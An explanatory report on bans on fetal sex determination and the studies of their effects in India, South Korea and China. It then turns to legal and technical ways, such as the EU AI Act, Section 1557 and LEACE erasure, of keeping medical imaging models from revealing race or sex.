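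One comparison used villages in districts on either side of Maharashtra's border, leaving out those closest to it. In the Maharashtra villages, the average ratio fell from 965.1 to 938.5 girls per 1,000 boys, a drop of 26.6. Across the border, it fell from 989.0 to 982.2, a drop of 6.8. Maharashtra's drop was 19.8 larger, and the estimate was 19.9 with all the other factors included.

| Places compared | Change in Maharashtra | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect of the law |
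|---|---|---|---|
| Villages closest to the border | −20.3 | −13.5 | 13.1 (not significant) |
| Other villages in border districts | −26.6 | −6.8 | 19.9 (weakly significant) |
| Villages outside the border districts, in Maharashtra and neighbouring states | −34.3 | −7.2 | 26.4 |
| All villages in Maharashtra and neighbouring states | −28.4 | −7.5 | 21.7 |
| All villages in 19 large states | −28.4 | −8.8 | 23.3 |
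| Towns across India | −40.9 | −28.7 | 13.9 |

When the equation for the 19 states was changed to allow factors such as literacy to have different effects with and without the law, the estimate fell to 13.7 girls per 1,000 boys. This is the low end of the range of 14 to 26 that Nandi and Deolalikar give as their main result. Three smaller comparisons of towns gave estimates of 17 to 20, but none was statistically significant.

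Nandi and Deolalikar had expected a weak result close to the border. Before 1996, couples in Maharashtra could cross into a state without a ban and have the test there. Maharashtra's law would then have made little difference in villages near the border, and the national law would have stopped families on both sides from getting the test at the same clinics.

Nandi and Deolalikar also estimate that the law led to at least 106,000 more girls. This total combines 81,500 girls in villages with 24,500 in towns, although the paper's conclusion places them all in rural areas. At 13.7 extra girls per 1,000 boys, 81,500 girls corresponds to about six million boys, but rural India outside Maharashtra had many times that number under the age of seven. Nandi and Deolalikar call the estimate conservative but do not explain the gap, so the effect per 1,000 boys is the better figure to rely on.

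### Is Maharashtra a fair comparison?

The estimate assumes that, without the national law, the ratio would have changed by the same amount in Maharashtra as elsewhere. The law varied only between states, and a single state provides the comparison, so the sample of half a million villages is less informative than its size suggests. If anything else made the ratio fall faster in Maharashtra during the 1990s, such as a quicker spread of ultrasound clinics, the estimate would include that difference in the effect of the ban. The controls for doctors and health centres in each village would account for only part of the spread of clinics, because families could travel to one in town.

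Nandi and Deolalikar looked for evidence on this assumption in household surveys and judged what they found "not fully conclusive." The surveys rely on mothers' memories, and the yearly ratios fluctuate because the samples are small.

Other problems would also make the estimate too low. Some of the Maharashtra children counted in 1991 were born before the state's own ban, so part of that ban's benefit came during the decade under study and narrowed the gap between the states. The national Act may also have led Maharashtra to enforce its existing law better, which would have narrowed the gap further.

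But the estimate could also be too high. Suppose Maharashtra's ban worked well at first and then weakened as families found ways around it. The ratio there would have fallen in the 1990s for that reason alone, and the comparison would overstate the national law's effect because that law was newer. In that case, Maharashtra's ban would have delayed sex selection more than it prevented it.

Birth records from Maharashtra raise doubts about whether its ban worked even at first. *Banning of fetal sex determination and changes in sex ratio in India* (Ahankari, Myles and colleagues, 2015) analysed every live birth that the state registered from 1980 to 2011. Converted from the paper's figures for boys per girl, the ratio was about 900 girls per 1,000 boys in 1980, 808 in 2003 and 861 in 2011. A statistical test for changes in the trend's direction found one around 2004 and none around 1988, the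 year of the ban.

If the state's ban had little effect, a very similar national law is unlikely to have raised the ratio elsewhere by 14 to 26. The simpler explanation would be that Maharashtra's ratio was worsening faster for other reasons. But Nandi and Deolalikar saw a clear break in Maharashtra's ratio after 1988 in their survey data.

The birth register may exaggerate the shortage of girls, because families probably registered girls less often than boys. It recorded 808 girls per 1,000 boys in 2003, while the 2001 census counted an average of 938 in the state's villages and 901 in its towns. Changes in registration could also account for some of the trend.

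The turn around 2004 is more encouraging for supporters of a ban because it came soon after the 2003 amendment. Ahankari and colleagues suggest that the stronger law may finally have restricted access to sex determination. But their study has no comparison group, so a change in attitudes or family incomes at the same time could also explain the turn.

### Evidence from family histories

Later studies used surveys that asked women about every child they had given birth to. Nandi (2015), in *The Unintended Effects of a Ban on Sex-Selective Abortion on Infant Mortality*, found that the law made a female birth significantly more likely. Dasgupta and Sharma report his estimate as a 1% rise in the odds. In a population with 900 girls per 1,000 boys at birth, that would add nine girls per 1,000 boys, somewhat fewer than the census study implies. Birth data also separate the ban's effect on sex selection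 from what happens to girls after birth, while the child sex ratio combines the two. But the comparison state was again Maharashtra, so this result depends on the same assumption.

Rastogi and Sharma (2022), in *Unwanted daughters*, tried to reduce that dependence by adding a second comparison state, Jammu and Kashmir, whose ban came later. They used the birth histories of about 235,000 women. Within each state, they also compared families whose first child was a girl with families whose first child was a boy. The sex of a first child is close to random, because few parents select it, but parents who have a girl first are much more likely to use sex selection in later pregnancies. An effective ban should therefore raise the share of girls among later births mainly in families whose first child was a girl.

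After the ban, the chance of a female birth in families with a first-born girl rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with families with a first-born boy. A rise of that size would take a group from about 860 girls per 1,000 boys to 950. This effect is much larger than in the other studies, as expected among the families most inclined to select for sex. It was larger still in the poorer 60% of households, probably because wealthier ones could pay for an illegal test.

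Comparing families with a first-born girl to those with a first-born boy removes any influence that affects both equally, such as a general tendency to forget daughters in surveys. It does not remove the effect of sex selection spreading faster in the comparison states, because that too would appear mainly in families with a first-born girl. The second state helps with this problem, but two states are still few, and Jammu and Kashmir differs from the rest of India in many ways.

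Some researchers have found no effect. Nandi and Deolalikar describe a study by Subramanian and Selvaraj (2009) that compared the odds of a male birth before and after 1996 in five rounds of a national survey and found no significant difference. A comparison over time cannot show what would have happened without the law, and stable odds while ultrasound was spreading could even mean that the law helped. Bhattacherjee (2016) found that Maharashtra's earlier ban had little impact. This is a more serious challenge because most of the positive results depend on that state.

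Together, the studies make it likely that the Act prevented some sex selection in its first years, but they do not establish how much. Although the positive estimates come from several data sets, they all rely on the same comparison state, where the sex ratio was worsening unusually fast.

### How a ban can help while the ratio falls

A ban can slow the growth of sex selection without stopping it. Two changes made sex selection more common in India in the years when the Act took effect. The government liberalised imports, and the number of ultrasound machines rose sharply after 1995. Couples also wanted fewer children, which gave parents who insisted on a son more reason to select. By chance alone, about 24% of couples with two children have no son, compared with about 3% of those with five.

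In the border districts outside Maharashtra, the ratio fell by 6.8 after the law took effect. If Maharashtra's villages are a fair guide, it would have fallen by about 26.6 without the law. The law may therefore have prevented about three-quarters of the expected decline, but the census alone shows only that a decline followed the ban. One Health Trust (2014), a research institute, similarly concludes from Nandi's findings that the Act reduced the pace of sex selection without reversing the trend.

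Sex-selective abortion remained widespread after the Act took effect. Rastogi and Sharma cite an estimate that parents aborted as many as 480,000 female fetuses a year between 1995 and 2005, or about 2.4 million in the five years between the start of the Act and the 2001 census. If the law saved 106,000 girls in that time, it prevented about one such abortion for every 23 that took place. Even if it saved ten times as many, more than two took place for each one prevented. Official survey figures cited by Ahankari and colleagues show that roughly 909 girls were born per 1,000 boys in India in 2010–12, compared with about 943 in Asian countries.

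A supporter can reply that a law should be judged by the harm it prevents, and that saving some girls is worthwhile even if most families who want the test still get it. This argument is strongest if the ban itself does little harm, which is less certain for girls whose families did not want them and for patients whose doctors fear prosecution.

### South Korea's ban and its repeal

South Korea banned tests to identify fetal sex in 1987. Anyone who performed one faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. In 1990 the health ministry suspended the licences of eight doctors, which the press reported widely, and the government stepped up enforcement again in 1994. South Korea is a small country with a tightly regulated health system, so conditions there should favour such a law.

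South Korea's sex ratio at birth, the number of boys born per 100 girls, kept climbing after 1987 and peaked in 1990, a Year of the Horse, which many Koreans considered unlucky for girls. It then declined, and by 2008 it was close to the natural level of about 106.

That year the Constitutional Court considered complaints from a father whose obstetrician had refused to tell him the sex of a fetus and from an obstetrician who had been temporarily barred from practising after telling parents. The judges accepted that the law had a legitimate purpose but objected that it applied to the whole pregnancy, as Fox News' *South Korea relaxes ban on disclosure of fetal gender* reported. Few women would abort after the sixth month because of the danger to themselves, so banning disclosure in the later months restricted parents and doctors without protecting many fetuses. The court also questioned whether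 the sex ratio was still a serious social problem.

A narrower rule replaced the old one and forbade medical staff to reveal the sex before 32 weeks. On 28 February 2024 the court struck that down too, by six votes to three, according to The Korea Times' *Fetus gender test ban before 32 weeks of pregnancy ruled unconstitutional* (2024). The majority held that restricting disclosure was not an appropriate way to protect fetal life. It also found that the rule interfered too much with parents' right to obtain information about their fetus, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules Medical Law Unconstitutional for Prohibiting Fetal Gender Disclosure*. Parliament deleted the clause that December. The vote was 280 in favour with six abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pink?*

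The court's reasoning supports Indian parents less strongly than South Korean ones, because a restriction on what parents may know is easier to justify when many of them would act on the answer. South Korea's imbalance had almost gone by 2008, but India's was still substantial 15 years after its ban took effect.

### Falling demand for sons

Monica Das Gupta of the University of Maryland argues in *Is banning sex-selection the best approach for reducing prenatal discrimination?* (2017) that bans have a limited effect and that governments do better to reduce the demand for sons. In South Korea, where the economy and society were changing quickly, surveys recorded a rapid decline in the preference for sons before the sex ratio began to fall. A 1989 reform of family law gave daughters and sons equal inheritance rights, and from the mid-1990s a government media campaign warned of a future shortage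 of girls.

She also points out that parents who badly wanted a son could still find a test. In 2002, 15 years after the ban, there were 141 boys for every 100 girls among third and later children. Abortion was also illegal in most circumstances, yet there were about 79 abortions for every 100 live births in 2005.

This is good evidence that the ban did not stop determined parents, but it may still have affected others. The media campaign, legal reforms and stricter enforcement overlapped, and Korea has no equivalent of Maharashtra that would help separate their effects. Nandi and Deolalikar cite 1995 research in which Park and Cho credited the 1990 restrictions with some success.

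Das Gupta adds that the ratio did not rise again after the ban ended in 2008. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because disclosure before 32 weeks remained illegal until 2024, and that period covered nearly all the time when a woman was likely to have an abortion. Births since 2024 are a better test of what happens without a ban, but only in a country where few parents still insist on a son.

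China provides her clearest case. It banned sex-selective abortion in 1994, and in the 2000s the government tried to use its family planning staff to enforce the ban. Local workers monitored women in their second pregnancy, because many couples could have a second child only if the first was a girl. Among second births, the ratio fell from 152 boys per 100 girls in the 2000 census to 130 in the 2010 census. But parents responded by selecting the sex of their first child. First births made up nearly two-thirds of the total, and the overall ratio stayed at about 120.

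The Chinese result shows that enforcement can change behaviour when officials watch people closely. Reducing demand is more reliable, because parents who no longer want a son have no reason to avoid monitoring. In Das Gupta's view, equal inheritance, women in local government and television programmes that change attitudes can all have an effect within a few years. She found no evaluations of the Indian and Chinese publicity campaigns specifically about the value of daughters, so part of her alternative was as hard to assess as the bans.

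A country can combine a public campaign with enforcement, as India did in 2015 when it launched Beti Bachao Beti Padhao ("Save Girls, Educate Girls"). The program paired a mass media campaign with stricter enforcement of the PCPNDT Act, at first in 100 districts. Dasgupta and Sharma cite a study of births from 2005 to 2016 in the northern state of Haryana, which found a significant improvement in the sex ratio at birth. The study compared the state only with its own past, and it could not separate the effects of the campaign and the enforcement because they began together.

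## Use restrictions written for AI models

India's ban on revealing fetal sex covers both finding out the sex and telling the family. Rules for AI vary in which acts they forbid. The European Union bans some systems that infer a person's race. An American rule forbids hospitals from discriminating by race or sex when they use software to help make decisions. The owners of medical data and models use contracts that mostly restrict who may have the data and for what purpose. None of these rules requires a developer to remove race or sex from a model.

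### Europe's ban on inferring race

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts "biometric categorisation", which means sorting people into groups by their bodily or behavioural data. It bans selling, deploying or using an AI system that does this to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban took effect in February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many other duties, but according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing that was already in force.

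The list does not include sex or age, so the ban does not cover a system that infers the sex of a fetus. It does not include health either. If it did, the ban would cover much of diagnostic AI.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* breaks the provision into five conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must market, deploy or use the system. The system must be a biometric categorisation system, categorise people individually, use their biometric data to do so, and have the purpose of inferring one of the listed traits.

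A chest X-ray could well count as biometric data under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it doesn't require that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The Commission's examples include the pattern of veins in a hand and the electrical signals of the heart, and an embedding made from an identifiable patient's X-ray seems close to these. Truly anonymous images would fall outside the definition because they are not personal data.

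### Does a diagnostic model that encodes race break the ban?

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act almost certainly does not ban a network built to find fluid around the lungs, even if a probe can recover race from its embeddings. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only systems "which have as their objective to deduce or infer" a listed trait, and this network has a different objective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the intended inference triggers the ban and that biometric analysis alone does not. By this logic, even a model that relies on race to make its diagnosis would be outside Article 5(1)(g), though it might break discrimination law.

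The answer changes once someone attaches a probe, since the encoder and probe together form a system that assigns patients to racial groups. An insurer that ran this system on applicants' scans would probably meet all five conditions, whatever the encoder's original purpose, because the Commission counts any misuse that amounts to a forbidden practice as "use".

The encoder's developer is in a less certain position. The Commission expects developers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to be used in a forbidden way, and to take proportionate measures against foreseeable misuse. Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can infer race from X-rays, so a developer can hardly call this misuse unforeseeable. But the Commission accepts that when a ban depends on the user's purpose, as this one does, a developer may have to rely mainly on instructions and terms of use, which in effect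 pass the use-ban on to its customers.

Several exceptions narrow the ban further. The Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so experiments like those of Gichoya and colleagues remain lawful. People who use a system for purely personal reasons also have no duties as users, unless what they do is criminal. This exception does not cover doctors at work.

The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Commission explains that developers may need such labels to check that a dataset represents all groups equally. A hospital might therefore argue that it can use a model to fill in missing race labels before comparing error rates. But the Commission adds that the ban still applies when someone categorises the data to infer race, and using a model to label X-rays by race seems to involve doing that. The Commission's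 own medical example, sorting patients' images by skin or eye colour to help diagnose cancer, does not raise this problem.

Developers could also evade a test based on a system's objective. The Future of Privacy Forum asks how the ban will apply to systems that don't explicitly infer a sensitive trait but make similar outcomes possible. For example, a product could sort patients into numbered clusters that match racial groups. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the developer's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a regulator would start from evidence that the developer wrote. To prove a different objective, the regulator would probably need internal messages or its own tests of the model.

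### Data protection law on inferred traits

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of personal data, including data on health and on racial or ethnic origin. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as when the patient gives explicit consent or the processing is necessary for medical diagnosis. The protection also covers inferred data. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a case against Meta (C-252/21) in which the EU's Court of Justice held that processing that can reveal protected information counts as processing that information. A hospital that infers a patient's race from an X-ray is therefore processing racial data, even if the patient never stated their race.

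Read literally, the court's test could also cover embeddings, because an embedding allows anyone with a suitable probe to reveal race, even if nobody intends to. The GDPR would then be much broader than the AI Act's ban, since it would apply to what a model encodes. However, the Meta case concerned online services, and a court might not extend the test to information that only a specially trained classifier can recover.

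For a hospital, the question may matter little in practice. An X-ray is already health data, so the hospital needs an exception before it processes the image, and the exception for diagnosis would normally cover the embedding too. The law has more effect when someone reuses a scan or an embedding for another purpose, because they need their own legal ground. Sex and age are not specially protected, but a fetal scan is health data about the mother.

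The AI Act and the GDPR may conflict over consent. A patient could explicitly consent to a company inferring their ethnic origin from a scan, which the GDPR can permit, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The Commission considers that the AI Act narrows what data protection law would otherwise allow. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that by its own terms the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, and calls for further guidance.

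The EU has moved towards allowing more use of sensitive data for fairness testing. The July 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for some processing to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers need such data because they cannot measure how often a model misses disease in each racial group without knowing the patients' race.

### The American rule on discriminatory decisions

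Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains are any tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions. These include AI models that read X-rays but not software for scheduling appointments. The rule binds hospitals, other health care providers and insurers, according to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. It generally doesn't bind companies that only sell them software.

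The text reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits a hospital from discriminating through its use of a tool. It also requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" race, sex or another protected attribute, and then to try to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

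The second part suits a kidney formula that asks for the patient's race better than a neural network. The input to an X-ray model is a grid of pixels, which few people would call a variable that measures race, even though a model can infer race from it. On a plain reading, a hospital does not have to identify an imaging model as a risk unless staff also enter something like the patient's age or sex. The general ban would still apply if the hospital discriminated by using the model, but the duty to look for problems probably does not cover attributes that a model has learned by itself.

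Where the duty applies, it is loosely defined. HHS told hospitals in a letter on AI that the rule does not prescribe which steps they must take, and McDermott notes that the rule sets no schedule for assessing a tool.

The 2024 rule's section on decision tools remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule still applies.

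A July 2026 change may matter more for imaging. HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact occurs when a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. One of the deleted provisions had banned "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. LeadingAge adds that the change is limited to Title VI, so the wording of the Section 1557 rule has not changed.

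Even so, the change makes enforcement against a biased imaging model less likely. When a model misses more disease in Black patients, the disparity is usually unintended, and an agency that rejects liability for unintended effects under one civil rights law may be reluctant to impose it under another. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, so a hospital that found a large gap and kept using the model would be at greater legal risk than one that never checked. That gives hospitals a reason not to measure error rates by race, which undermines the rule's aim.

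### Contracts for X-ray collections and open models

Researchers who want to use MIMIC-CXR, the Boston X-ray collection, must complete training in research ethics and sign a data use agreement. They promise to use the images only for research, not to share them, and not to try to identify any patient. Stanford's agreement for CheXpert limits the images to non-commercial research and forbids users from redistributing them or re-identifying patients.

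These agreements protect patients' identities but do not specifically mention race or sex. Gichoya and colleagues trained race classifiers on both collections and published the results. A clause against inferring race would have blocked the research that revealed the problem, unless the clause exempted such studies.

Google's MedGemma, a family of medical models first released in 2025, comes with a licence for the model itself. Anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights and retrain them. The licence requires users to obey the law and to pass its restrictions on with any copy or modified version. Google's documentation warns that the outputs are not meant to directly guide diagnosis or treatment without independent verification.

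Because MedGemma's licence requires users to obey the law, it forbids different things in different countries. It rules out using the model to reveal fetal sex in India, but that clause would not stop a clinic in a country where telling parents is legal. The European Commission expects developers to exclude forbidden practices in their terms of use, but the ban on those practices binds an organisation that uses the system even if the terms never mention it. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt it from the ban. A contract adds a second party who can act on a breach, and some contracts apply in places without a relevant law.

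### Who is bound and who could notice a breach

| Rule | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) | Inferring race and other listed traits | Developers, and hospitals or companies that use the system | Regulators, staff or customers |
| GDPR | Inferring, using or disclosing health or ethnic data without a legal ground | Organisations that handle the data | Data protection authorities, or patients who ask for their records |
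| Section 1557 rule | Discriminatory decisions | Hospitals, other providers and insurers | Anyone who can compare results between groups |
| X-ray data agreements | Identifying patients and passing on images | Researchers who sign | The data owner, if images or results appear in public |
| MedGemma licence | Unlawful use, among other things | Anyone who accepts the terms | Google, if the use becomes public |

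Only the GDPR directly restricts disclosure of a trait, and it mainly protects patients from other people learning about them. Unlike the Indian law, none of the five rules keeps information from the patient's own family when the patient wants them to have it.

Discriminatory decisions are the easiest breach to detect from outside because they leave a pattern in the results. A hospital or researcher with patients' records can count missed diagnoses in each group without examining the model itself. Inferring a forbidden attribute may leave no such pattern, since someone who has downloaded a model and has X-rays can train a probe on their own computer without the patients or the model's developer knowing. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national regulator, but patients are unlikely to suspect that a chest X-ray has revealed their race.

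A developer that runs the model on its own servers is better placed to detect misuse. The Commission expects developers to act when they learn that a customer is misusing a system, and notes that they may discover misuse if they operate the system through a platform they control. But if the model returns embeddings, the developer sees only an ordinary request, because the customer can run the probe for the forbidden attribute elsewhere.

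### Enforcement over medical images

No regulator appears to have publicly penalised anyone under these rules for inferring a protected attribute from a medical image or for using an imaging model that discriminates. India has convicted people under its law on fetal sex, but those convictions were for how people used ultrasound and did not involve neural networks.

The American agency does use Section 1557. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had violated Section 1557 and Title VI, but the case concerned admissions. None of the announcements that HHS listed for its civil rights office between late April and July 2026 concerns a decision tool, though they include settlements over ransomware and a delayed deadline for accessible websites. This is weak evidence that the office is not pursuing cases about such tools, since it can investigate without announcing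 it.

In Europe, a company that engages in a forbidden practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the ban, so regulators have had little time to build a case. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could make some developers of medical devices document and test their models more thoroughly, but the July 2026 amendment delayed those duties by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to August 2028.

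## The case for removing the attribute

Supporters of capability removal would take the attribute out before the model or the data reaches the user, because people can infer race or sex from a scan in private, even where rules forbid it. If a model does not encode fetal sex, nobody needs to trust the clinic that runs it not to reveal it, whether or not the clinic's country has a law against revealing it or sends inspectors.

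Removal also keeps a model from basing diagnoses on race, a harm that a ban on disclosure does not address. The model cannot use race if its final layer receives no information about it. Removal may reduce performance only slightly when the attribute has little to do with disease, as Kim and colleagues found when they removed linearly encoded information about sex.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects removal to the principle of least privilege, a rule in computer security that people should get only the access their task requires. Hospitals can share embeddings instead of scans because embeddings take up less space and later training on them needs less compute. A team training a detector for collapsed lungs needs embeddings that reveal collapsed lungs, but it doesn't need to learn anything else about the patients.

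All of this assumes that the attribute is gone. Developers can try to remove it by editing the embeddings or the scans, training the network differently, or choosing other training data, but most of these methods guarantee much less than its complete removal.

### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear probe gives each embedding x the score w · x + b, where b is a constant. The weights w define a direction, and the probe responds only to how far an embedding lies along it. Deleting that part of the embedding makes the probe useless:

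Px = x − w (w · x) / (w · w)

After this edit, w · Px is 0 for every patient, so everyone gets the same score, b. The nullspace of w is the set of points where w · x = 0.

Deleting one direction is rarely enough, because real embeddings hold the same information in several directions and a new probe can find another. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a probe, delete its direction, and repeat the process on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common group. If the attribute has two values, each round removes one dimension from the embedding.

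They tested the method on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Before the edits, a linear classifier perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same edited embeddings, so a developer who tried only that one would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

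Another of their results suggests that people are poor at guessing where an attribute lies. Removing ten directions that the method had learned cut a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten that people had chosen from word pairs such as "he" and "she" left it at 80.7%. The same problem probably arises in medical images, where radiologists often cannot say which part of a scan reveals a patient's sex.

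Repeated deletion also damages other information. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from embeddings of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages protected about as well as 35 rounds of deletion and changed the rest of the embedding less.

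### LEACE and the zero-covariance condition

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly what an edit must achieve to defeat linear probes. Let z be the attribute, with 1 for boys and −1 for girls. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every number xᵢ in the embedding satisfies

Cov(xᵢ, z) = 0

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. When z has two values, its covariance with xᵢ is a multiple of the difference between the boys' and girls' averages for xᵢ, so it is zero exactly when those averages match.

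Giving boys and girls the same average embedding defeats linear probes because a linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average embedding. Both groups then have the same average score. Probe training uses a penalty for errors that curves upwards, so the average penalty for a spread of scores is never lower than the penalty for their average. Replacing each fetus's score with its group's average therefore cannot raise the average penalty. Since that average is the same for both groups, a probe that ignores the embedding and gives every fetus the same score can do at least as well as any linear probe that uses the embedding.

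Many edits meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. For an attribute with two values, its formula comes down to

r(x) = x − c [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Here c lists the covariances between the embedding's numbers and the attribute, μ is the average embedding, and the matrix Σ describes how the embedding's numbers vary with one another. The fraction is the best linear estimate of the attribute for each patient, and LEACE subtracts it along the direction that separates the groups.

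A small example from Belrose and colleagues shows the effect, with invented fetal scans in place of their abstract points:

| Scan | Sex | Original embedding | Second number deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | boy | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | girl | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| C | boy | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| D | girl | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The boys' average is (0, 1) and the girls' is (0, −1), so only the second number differs by sex on average. Its covariance with sex is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1, so c = (0, 1). The fraction in the formula equals the second number minus the first, which gives 1, −1, 1 and −1 for the four scans. These are exactly the values for their sex. Subtracting the fraction from the second number makes it equal to the first.

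Deleting the whole second number would also hide sex, but the average squared change would be 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE changes less because it keeps the part of the second number that repeats the first.

In this example, no probe of any kind can recover sex, because scans A and B end up identical. Real embeddings seldom end up identical after an edit. Suppose the boys' second numbers were 2 and −2 after an edit, and the girls' were both 0. The averages would match and a linear probe would learn nothing, but squaring the number would identify every boy. A small neural network can learn a very similar function.

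LEACE removes much less of the embedding than repeated nullspace projection does. To erase part-of-speech information from a language model's embeddings, Belrose and colleagues removed only 17 dimensions with LEACE, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left traces that a linear classifier could find. Because LEACE does so little damage, they could apply it to every layer of a language model in turn. A developer of imaging models might want to do the same, since Song and Shmatikov found that censoring one layer left the attribute available in others.

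### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only the embeddings that the developer used to fit the edit. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe trained and tested on those embeddings will always score exactly 0.5, so that score doesn't show whether the edit works on new patients. The error on new patients tends to grow with the length of the embedding and shrink as the developer fits the edit on more patients.

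Fitting the edit also requires examples labeled with the attribute. To erase fetal sex, a developer would have to collect scans of fetuses whose sex is known, perhaps by matching the scans to birth records. Someone could use the same labeled scans to train a fetal sex classifier, which Indian law is meant to keep out of clinics.

LEACE edits the embedding after the encoder produces it. It can protect embeddings that a hospital sends out, but someone who has both the encoder and the scan can compute the unedited embedding.

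Some researchers have tried to erase nonlinear traces as well. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that trains a neural network as the probe and uses its gradients to decide how to move each embedding. Its loss is

L = ½ (log p − log(1 − p))²

where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the attribute. The loss is zero when p is 0.5, so the method pushes each embedding towards a point where the probe is undecided. This does not guarantee that another network will be undecided there too. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

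### Erasing sex, age and race from chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari provide the most detailed test of LEACE on radiology models. They took 15,000 patients each from CheXpert and from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and computed embeddings with three frozen encoders. RAD-DINO learned from radiology images, BiomedCLIP from biomedical images and their captions, and DINOv2 from general images. Linear probes could read the patients' attributes from all of them:

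| Encoder | CheXpert: sex | CheXpert: age | CheXpert: race | NIH: sex | NIH: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 | – | – |
| RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The age probes classified patients into four bands. The NIH collection has no race labels, and the study did not run DINOv2 on it. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so its CheXpert results may be higher than they would be on images from a new hospital. But DINOv2, which is not a specialised medical model, scored 0.98 for sex, so leaving radiology images out of training would not have hidden patients' sex.

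Askari and Golnari then used LEACE to erase sex, age and race together from the CheXpert embeddings of two encoders. They fitted it on every patient, including those they would later test, which gave the method its best chance. New linear probes and small neural networks then looked for what was left:

| Encoder and attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Neural network, before | Neural network, after |
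|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |

LEACE worked as intended for age and race, where linear probes fell close to chance. The probe for sex on RAD-DINO still scored 0.683, but this probably doesn't contradict the proof, because Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on individual X-rays and ran the probes on each patient's average embedding. A patient with ten X-rays counted ten times in the fit but only once for the probe, so the group averages could match across X-rays and still differ across patients.

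The neural network probe's results matter more for a forbidden attribute, because an adversarial user can choose any probe. Erasure made BiomedCLIP's embeddings much less informative about age and race. Sex on RAD-DINO was the easiest attribute to read before erasure, and erasure made almost no difference to it. If a fetal ultrasound model encoded sex as thoroughly as RAD-DINO does, LEACE would stop only people who relied on linear probes.

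Askari and Golnari mainly wanted to know whether encoding such attributes also makes it easier to discover that a patient's scans were in the training data. They trained 200 diagnostic classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell who had been included. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, a patient's risk of being identified this way had essentially no relation to how strongly the embedding encoded that patient's attributes.

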